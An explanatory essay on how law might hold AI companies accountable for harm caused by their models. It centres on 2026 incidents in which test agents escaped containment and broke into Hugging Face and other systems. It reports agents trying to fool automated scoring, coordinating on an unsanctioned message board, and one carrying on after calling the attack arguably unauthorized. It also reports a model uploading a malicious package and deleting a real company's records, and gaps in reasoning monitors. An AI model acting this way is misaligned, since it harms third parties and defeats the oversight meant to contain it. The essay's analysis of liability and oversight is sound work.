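# Legal accountability for AI companies after harmful model behaviour: the calls and the duties lawmakers have considered

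## The incidents, the apologies and the calls for legal duties

Legal accountability for AI companies concerns what the law requires of a company when an artificial-intelligence model that it built, or offers to others, causes harm. The company may have to explain itself to a regulator or a court, pay the people harmed, or face a penalty. It may also owe nothing. A model is a program that a company trains on large amounts of data and that produces text, images or computer commands in response to instructions. Some models, known as chatbots, only converse. AI agents also carry out tasks on computers, such as running code, opening websites and logging in to accounts.

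For some years, the harm AI companies apologised for was mostly what chatbots and image generators showed people on a screen. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each confirmed that models they were testing had got into other organisations' computers. The companies published accounts of the incidents and promised changes. Several members of Congress responded that a company should not decide for itself how much to explain, and some also wanted it to be liable for the damage.

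### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where programmers share models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its internal systems. It did not know whose model the agents were using. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that give access to a service. The company had found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public downloads, and it was still checking whether the break-in had affected customers' data. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement.

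Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that the agents were its own (OpenAI, 2026). It had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software, on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI ran them without the full safeguards of its public products because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The agents left the closed environment meant to contain them and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them cheat on the test.

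The scale became clear on 26 August, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the findings of three outside researchers, two from its own staff and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Later debate has relied on the figures in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Many had been given test tasks that had no solution and were trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Their assumptions about the scoring were wrong, and OpenAI later noted that the effort did not improve their results.

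These numbers are fairly reliable as estimates. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full transcripts, but the transcripts were so long that they had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they called often unreliable. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also acknowledged that its editing was influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future. A larger limitation is that OpenAI and METR had agreed to study only how the agents under study behaved. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies, and it did not check OpenAI's own report. The evidence a court would care about most, on what the company knew and what it did about it, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own account.

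The damage was limited. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a small amount of private data. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but put its goal first anyway, while others declined to join.

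### What OpenAI admitted, and when

OpenAI titled its July announcement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which does not identify whose models caused the incident. In the text, the company accepted that its models were behind the break-in and called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". In an update a week later, it added that it took seriously its "responsibility to identify and prepare for risks" from capable systems. That wording does not address who pays for any harm. Of the two companies' July announcements, only the one from Hugging Face, the victim, included the word "sorry", in an apology to its users for the disruption.

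OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), went much further. The company wrote that the behaviour "fell well short of where we want to be" and that "this incident should never have occurred". It also disclosed details that no outsider could have supplied. In late May an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what that meant, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had told the public. The company conceded that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

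OpenAI already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It admitted that it used the system on much of its other work but not on these tests, even though they were the riskiest. The company wrote that the version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face, if it had been running. The July version may have been worse.

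OpenAI did not concede that it had broken any legal obligation or owed anyone money, which matters as much for the law as what it did concede. It maintained that it had tested the containment beforehand and that the agents had got past it through flaws nobody knew about. It also stressed that the incident had not affected its own customers' data.

In its update of 28 July, OpenAI admitted that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, using two in the operation and only reading the other two. It added that "a few accounts" more had turned up in other tests. On the same day, Axios reported in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, had confirmed that the agents had hacked one of its customers' assets. OpenAI separately disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries during tests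 run by others, including the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Researchers led by a group named the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, an incident OpenAI already knew about. On 5 September, a day after the researchers published, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. (Misalignment means a model doing what its makers do not want.) OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach, with notice to the victim and disclosure the next day,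 but it did not do the same for the wiki because it considered that incident a research matter.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed United States government websites. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, reported that the agents had accessed public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and data of the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no use of the commission's credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to the commission's systems. This was much milder than the Hugging Face incident, and it would be a mistake to call both "hacking". The research lab Transluce made a more serious allegation, that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website. The department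 found no effect on its systems. Transluce also reported activity aimed at other federal agencies and at state governments, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had also reached Australian government sites, and the company was late in giving notice.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed incidents of its own. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In its first explanation, Anthropic emphasised the misconfiguration. It admitted a "failure of operational security", as quoted by TechSpot, and said the models seemed to have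 mistaken real targets for part of the exercise.

Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it reported a fourth case, from January, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. The company now found two faults in the models themselves. The first was biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. The second was what it called recklessness, "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

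In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to the public repository that most users of the Python programming language rely on. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

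Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and it thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also believed that none of this would have happened if the test environment had been sealed off as intended. That statement would probably interest a lawyer for an injured party, because it attributes the cause to something people had failed to do. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. The September assessment does not cover a further incident, which the UK institute reported on 4 August from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that the testers in that incident had given the model internet access on purpose.

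Meta and Google confirmed break-ins as well. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

### Earlier apologies, for chatbots

The older cases seem mild compared with these, but they show how companies choose what to apologise for. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's feature for generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate scenes, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, wrote on Google's blog that the feature had "missed the mark" and that the company was sorry it had not worked well. He declined to promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

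In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior that many experienced". It blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the software around the chatbot, and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

Around the start of 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which spread on X. X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Later in January, X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. An apology circulated, but Grok had written it at a user's request, so it commits xAI no more than Grok's other output does.

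### What an apology does in law, and the terms one needs

An apology expresses regret about something that has happened. It does not create a legal duty, which is a rule about what someone must do that a court or an official can enforce. Legal duties come from statutes, regulations that agencies make under those statutes, the accumulated decisions of courts (the common law) and contracts. Whether OpenAI had a legal obligation in July to contain its agents properly therefore does not depend on its statement that the incident should never have occurred.

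A promise that comes with an apology is only a little stronger than the apology itself. Under a rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face incident, staff are expected to pause the activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule seems good, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it. American courts generally enforce a promise only when the other side gave something in return, or sometimes when a person reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so. A general announcement to the public will seldom meet either condition. An apology can still be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and a public promise that a company breaks may count as deceiving consumers, but in both cases the duty comes from some other law.

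Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences, while liability is a legal obligation to pay damages or bear a penalty for harm. OpenAI explained a great deal in August, but it chose the scope of the outside review and could remove non-public information from the result, so this was more disclosure than accountability. A company can also be accountable without being liable, as when a legislative committee questions it in public and then takes no further action.

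The two main forms of liability are criminal and civil. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and asks for punishment, which may be a fine or, for a person, prison. It has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and it usually has to prove a state of mind, such as intent. In a civil case, an injured person or company, or sometimes a government agency, asks a court for money or for an order requiring the defendant to do or stop doing something. The claimant normally has to show only that its version is more likely true than not. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. The most important tort here is negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care.

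Hugging Face's report to law enforcement was a step toward a criminal case. Only Hugging Face can decide whether to bring a tort claim for the cost of rebuilding its machines, and there is some reason to doubt that it will. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI gave the company access to a restricted programme for cyber defenders. This cooperation is sensible between two firms with a common problem, but it means the victim of the year's best-documented incident may never sue.

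The role each company or person played also matters. The developer trains a model and decides how it is built and safeguarded. The deployer uses the model or offers it to others, and the user gives it instructions. OpenAI was both developer and deployer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, with no customer in between. In Anthropic's four incidents, an outside partner had built the exercises, so at least one other party might share responsibility. With Grok, xAI was the developer, X offered the chatbot to the public and users typed the requests. X directed its January 2026 warning at the users.

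### The letters to OpenAI

A group of House members led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote first. In a letter of 10 August, which Casar's office published, they complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs, asked about "any potential negligence on the part of OpenAI" and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules. OpenAI's reply referred them to its conference presentation, its blog post and the outside assessments, according to the follow-up letter from Casar's office, but these were already public. Two members of the House homeland security committee, the Republican Andy Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked for a briefing on why nobody had identified the activity sooner, according to the committee's Democrats.

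In the Senate, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote a letter on 9 September, after the wiki story, expressing "serious alarm" that the agents' campaign was wider than OpenAI had first disclosed. The letter, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released, also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that its newest model was harder to audit than earlier ones. The same week, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race between the companies.

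Two senators made further demands of OpenAI the next day, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess its models. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation through the subcommittee he chairs. He asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested records of its policies and its handling of rogue agents by 1 October, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. He called the decision to continue testing after the early warnings reckless and, as CyberScoop noted, accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its August report. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had investigated extensively and published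 a detailed report.

Hawley's charge of recklessness has a specific legal meaning. Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk, which is worse than carelessness. OpenAI's account only partly supports the charge. Somebody at the company saw the warning signs in May, but if the people who restarted the tests in July did not understand them, they could hardly have consciously disregarded the risk. Lawyers could argue over whether a company "knows" what one of its teams knows.

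### The hearing of 30 September

On 30 September 2026, Hawley's subcommittee, which covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined, as witnesses may unless they are subpoenaed. OpenAI said that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

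The chairman argued that AI systems are products, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it shuts down a hospital or a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that he was promoting a bill on this, which he and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy had announced but not yet introduced. He scorned the companies' requests for an exemption from antitrust law, which bars collusion between competitors. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* quoted him as saying that executives admit a product is out of control and immediately add, "But we're not responsible for it".

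Democrats on the panel put more weight on safety standards and reviews before any harm occurs. Andy Kim of New Jersey said that voluntary commitments would not be enough. AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments at the White House the day before, and President Trump had called them "morally binding". Blumenthal asked for support for a Hawley bill he had co-sponsored, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, talked about fraud and harm to children and asked the witnesses about transparency, information sharing and incident reporting.

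Two Republicans were more hesitant. Rick Scott of Florida warned repeatedly about the Chinese Communist Party and said the country had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China". Trump and others in the party have argued for restraint in regulation for the same reason. The argument has some force against rules that make a company wait for permission, but less against liability, which lets a company build what it likes and makes it pay for the damage. A large enough expected bill would still slow a company down, though. One witness, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, suggested that requiring American developers to put less effort into making their models more capable would also slow China's progress.

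Kokotajlo mainly asked for transparency. He wanted companies to be required to let third parties see their incident logs and to disclose how much computing power they devote to safety research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a requirement to preserve models' written reasoning.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave the fullest legal answer. He thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, could already do a good deal. He was less sure of the criminal law, because some hacking offences require proof of intent and their drafters had human beings in mind. He proposed that Congress give consumers a right to sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute,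 when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. He also wanted strict liability for serious physical injury or death, so that victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. This second proposal would not have covered the Hugging Face incident that the witnesses had come to discuss, because nobody was injured.

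## Who answers for what a model does

Ohm's proposals would let victims sue a developer or a deployer over what an AI agent did. To order a company to pay, a court needs a reason to hold it responsible for the agent's act, and judges developed most of those reasons with human beings in mind. A model is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, make a contract or be a party to a lawsuit. A company can do all of these, so Hugging Face could in principle sue OpenAI, but not the agents.

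A defendant could use this gap to argue that nobody is liable:

1. A person has to pay only for harm that the person's own act caused.
2. The harmful act was the model's, since nobody at the company chose it or knew about it.
3. The company's earlier act of building or releasing the model does not count as the cause, because the model's independent decision came in between and broke the chain of causation.
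4. The model cannot pay, because it is not a legal person.

The autonomy defence relies on the idea of a broken chain of causation, which comes from ordinary tort law. If a shop carelessly leaves a ladder outside and a stranger uses it to break into a house, the stranger's decision may relieve the shop of liability, unless the shop should have foreseen the break-in.

All four steps have to hold for the defence to work. Negligence law avoids the defence by looking at what people at the company did beforehand. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill on this defence, gives the example of a firm that sells navigation software for self-driving cars and skips recommended safety checks to save money. A car meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian's complaint is about the firm's own poor testing. The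 firm could still invoke the car's autonomy at the causation stage by arguing that its "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause.

### Chatbots that misinformed customers

Courts have mostly rejected the claim that the model, not the company, was responsible for the act. In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the request.

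In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and had caused the customer a loss when he reasonably relied on it. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He awarded the customer C$812.02, including interest and fees.

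Many accounts of *Moffatt* say Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Those words were the tribunal member's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to, and the airline never explained why it thought it was not liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis, repeats a news article that attributes the words to the airline. *Moffatt* is therefore weaker evidence on arguments about AI autonomy than its fame suggests. It is also a small-claims decision, which other courts do not have to follow.

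In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, heard a case about a chatbot's false claims. Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, used the chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. The chatbot falsely described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued for an order forbidding the claims.

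Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided what it would answer. It added that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web pages, which contained no false statement about the doctors. The judges were willing to assume that nobody had steered the individual answers, but they still attributed them to Aesthetify. They reasoned that the company had sufficient control because it had chosen to use the chatbot and could set its limits. As proof, they noted that after the complaint Aesthetify had an instruction and a word filter added, and the false claims stopped. They also relied on an earlier ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had treated contracts assembled by a program as the acts of the firm offering the program.

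The lawyer Marian Klingebiel points out in *Liability for AI* (2026) that, on this view, even correct programming does not excuse the operator. The ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal. The court ruled under unfair-competition law, and the consumer association sought an injunction and €260 in costs, not damages for an injury.

Another German court ruled in June 2026 that Google is liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), the judges rejected the defence that users can check for themselves and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google both built and offered the system, so the court had no separate deployer to consider.

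The law firm DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision when it published *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Its lawyers think the Canadian and German rulings may show courts in effect holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell people. That slightly overstates *Moffatt*, because the tribunal did find a lack of reasonable care, though it required little proof.

All these cases concern what a company told the public through its own service. They apply less clearly to an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers. OpenAI could answer the Hamm reasoning by arguing that it lost control when its agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. A court might respond that OpenAI had still chosen the task, the tools and the amount of monitoring.

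### Treating the model like an employee

An employer normally has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, directs it and can insure against its risks. All of this is also true of a company that deploys AI agents. Applying the same rule would treat the act as the model's but still make the company pay for it. This would help victims a good deal, because they would not have to find out what went wrong inside the company.

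Employer liability is hard to apply to AI agents because it usually depends on the employee having committed a wrong. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist without being careless, the employer is usually not liable. An AI agent has no duty of care to breach, so strictly speaking it never commits a wrong for which the company could be liable. A court or legislature could get around this by asking whether the same conduct would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it. That test seems workable for a break-in, but it is less clear how it would apply to mistakes no human would make, such as inventing a medical specialty.

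Part of the traditional law on agents, meaning people who act for others, avoids the difficulty because it does not require a wrong. Under the rule of apparent authority, a business is bound by a deal if its own conduct led the customer reasonably to believe that the person making the deal could speak for it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law-journal post, applies this rule to customer-service chatbots and concludes that a business should stand behind what its chatbot says. It cites a request for advice on a British legal forum about a chatbot that had offered 80% off to a customer, who then ordered more than £8,000 of goods. The seller's best reply would be that no reasonable customer would believe in such a discount. Apparent authority does not help a victim like Hugging Face, which never dealt with the AI agents or believed anything they told it.

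### Duties for the agents themselves

Lawmakers could also give AI agents legal duties directly, so that an agent could itself commit a legal wrong. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). The agents would have duties, such as not breaking into computers, but would not need rights. Developers would design them to refuse illegal orders, especially in high-stakes settings such as government.

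A court would then have a standard for judging what the agent did, and a legislature could make the company pay for the agent's breach, as an employer pays for an employee's. The proposal also assumes that agents can recognise a legal limit, and there is some evidence that they can. One of OpenAI's agents described the attack on Hugging Face as arguably unauthorized, and others declined to take part.

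But the agent that recognised the problem carried on. An agent has no money to pay damages and no reason to fear prison, so any deterrence has to work on the people behind it. A critic can fairly ask why the law should not put the duty on those people directly. Another worry is that companies would use the agent's duty to avoid responsibility themselves. The Senate committee's analysis quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns that moves toward legal personhood for AI could let those who profited from it escape liability. Giving agents duties without personhood need not have that effect, provided the statute makes the company pay. Otherwise, a victim who won against an agent would collect nothing.

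The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants to rule out legal personhood for AI. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), its summary of a bill it drafted for state legislatures, places responsibility on the companies behind a model and never on the model itself.

### Statutes that bar the autonomy defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) forbids the defence. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The Assembly had passed an earlier version by 70 votes to 1.

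Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". All other defences remain available, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The definition of AI covers much more than chatbots and agents. According to the Assembly analysis, public bodies that use AI are also exposed to liability.

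AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself. A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car, for example, would still have to prove that the navigation firm tested its software badly and that this led to the collision. The only change is that the firm could no longer argue that the car had decided for itself. This is also largely precautionary, because legislative staff found no defendant who had succeeded with that defence.

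Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025, after they had complained, the legislature added a clause preserving other defences, which addresses most of this concern. TechNet was still warning of strict liability in the final bill analysis. The text does not support that warning, because a company that took reasonable care can still defeat a negligence claim.

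What worries me less about the statute's opponents than its drafting can be put in one sentence:

The defences "the model acted on its own" and "nobody could have foreseen this" rest on nearly the same evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that AI systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers cannot foresee. The final Assembly analysis describes the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the enacted text expressly lets them offer evidence on foreseeability. A court should follow the text, so OpenAI could still argue in California that its agents had escaped through unknown flaws.

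The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, the bill behind the institute's summary, has a stricter clause, which rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The clause applies only to claims under the bill, which concern the most powerful models, and the claimant still has to show that the model was defective.

### Who controls what

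Barring the defence leaves open which company or person should answer. The developer controls the training data and the built-in safeguards. A developer that also runs the model on its own servers can monitor how people use the model, change it or switch it off. The deployer decides what the model is for, what instructions it gets, which accounts and tools it can access and whether a human approves its actions. The user controls the request and sometimes the permissions, but can rarely see why the model did what it did.

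Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The original developer chose to publish the model but can neither monitor these changes nor recall the copies. Under the institute's bill, the developer escapes responsibility as manufacturer only if it proves that someone else altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine retraining does not count as such an alteration, and neither does a change that the developer should have known the release would make possible. Since people are known to strip safeguards from open models, a developer would probably remain responsible for many of the resulting harms. Supporters can argue that the developer chose to take that risk. However, it might have to answer for strangers' changes for as long as copies circulate, which could discourage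 publication.

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a test of control for criminal cases. It would cover companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) lists the same items with "or" in place of "and". That is a large difference, because the "or" version could cover a business that deploys someone else's model but has no control over its training. Uthmeier had released no full text that would settle the wording, and legislators will not consider a bill before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

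Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the federal Stop Rogue AI Act a day after Uthmeier's announcement. Their bill is also about control, but in a technical sense. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding AI agents on a network, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them and cutting off their access, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. The institute would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

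The sponsors describe no rule on who pays for harm, but their bill could help victims with the more basic problem of finding out whose agent harmed them. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

### Dividing the loss

Often several parties are at fault and one of them cannot pay. Suppose an AI agent causes a loss of $10 million, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the user. The deployer is insolvent. If each party owes only its own share, the victim collects $6 million from the developer and $1 million from the user, and does not recover the remaining $3 million.

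Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole $10 million from any one of the liable parties. The developer is the obvious choice. After paying, it can claim contribution from the others, meaning their shares of the bill, but only the user can pay anything.

| | Each pays only its share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (60% at fault) | $6 million | $9 million |
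| Deployer (30%, insolvent) | $0 | $0 |
| User (10%) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Victim receives | $7 million | $10 million |

Either the victim or a solvent wrongdoer has to bear the missing $3 million. The case for joint and several liability is that the victim did nothing wrong, while the developer contributed to the harm and could have checked whether its customer was insured. The case against it is that the developer pays 50% more than its share, and that if only the user had money, the victim could collect everything from the user, who was 10% at fault. American states differ. California, for example, applies joint liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but generally limits each defendant to its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

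The institute's bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model if each one's conduct was a legally sufficient cause of it. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or offers one of the most powerful models, even for their own purposes, so an ordinary business customer could be a defendant. This contradicts the summary, which states that only the developers of those models would be liable.

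Contracts can move the loss again. In an indemnity, one party promises to reimburse another for what it has to pay. If the deployer in the example were solvent and had indemnified the developer, the deployer would bear $9 million of the loss despite having only 30% of the fault. The victim's rights would not change, because the victim never signed the contract. According to the institute, developers routinely impose such terms on customers who can do little to test or fix the model, though the bill's findings include no figures. Two well-advised companies might reasonably agree on such a split, especially if the deployer knows more about how it will use the model, but a small firm with no choice of terms is in a weaker position.

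The bill would void any promise to indemnify the developer of one of these models for liability under the bill. Developers could still promise to indemnify their customers. The bill would also void terms of service in which users waive their claims or accept a particular court in advance. This last rule could conflict with federal law if applied to clauses that send disputes to private arbitration, which federal law generally protects.

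Existing law limits how far a company can use its terms to avoid liability. Air Canada also tried to rely on its conditions of carriage, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether a well-drafted clause would have protected the airline.

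## The duty of reasonable care

California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its model, but an injured person still has to show what the company did wrong. American courts usually decide that under negligence law, which the Trump administration is also relying on. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that the law may not be strong enough, and few precedents show how careful a developer has to be.

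### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements, and the claimant has to prove all of them:

1. Duty: the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in the claimant's position.
2. Breach: the defendant did less than a reasonably careful company would have done in the same circumstances.
3. Causation: the breach led to the harm, and the link between them is close enough for the law to count.
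4. Damage: the claimant suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

A judge normally decides whether there was a duty, and a jury decides whether the defendant breached it. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends, often before the claimant has seen any of the defendant's internal records. Such a dismissal would badly hurt the victim of an AI incident, because the company holds most of the evidence about what went wrong.

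Both duty and causation depend partly on foreseeability. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised it beforehand as a real possibility. The defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it came about. A claimant would reply to OpenAI's argument about unknown flaws that the general danger was obvious, since the company had built a closed environment for these very tests. This reply seems stronger if a court defines the harm broadly, as "agents get out and attack someone", than if it asks whether this particular route was foreseeable.

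What counts as foreseeable also changes as incidents accumulate. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see attacks by AI agents as a foreseeable risk and will expect companies that use agents to have reasonable protection. A company could therefore find it harder to defend its conduct after a break-in in 2027 than after the same break-in in July 2026. In principle, jurors should judge a company by what it could have known at the time, but Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that they may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

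### Strangers and purely financial losses

Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI covering the tests. That would not matter much if the injuries were physical. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a car manufacturer over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer, and other states followed. Someone run over by a self-driving car likewise needs no contract to sue.

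Claims by strangers are difficult because a company generally has no duty to protect people from what somebody else does. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as that between a therapist and a patient who threatens to kill someone. If a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the developer can argue that it had no duty to protect the bank from the criminal because it had no special relationship with either. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make about Hugging Face, because no outside user had told the agents to do anything. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

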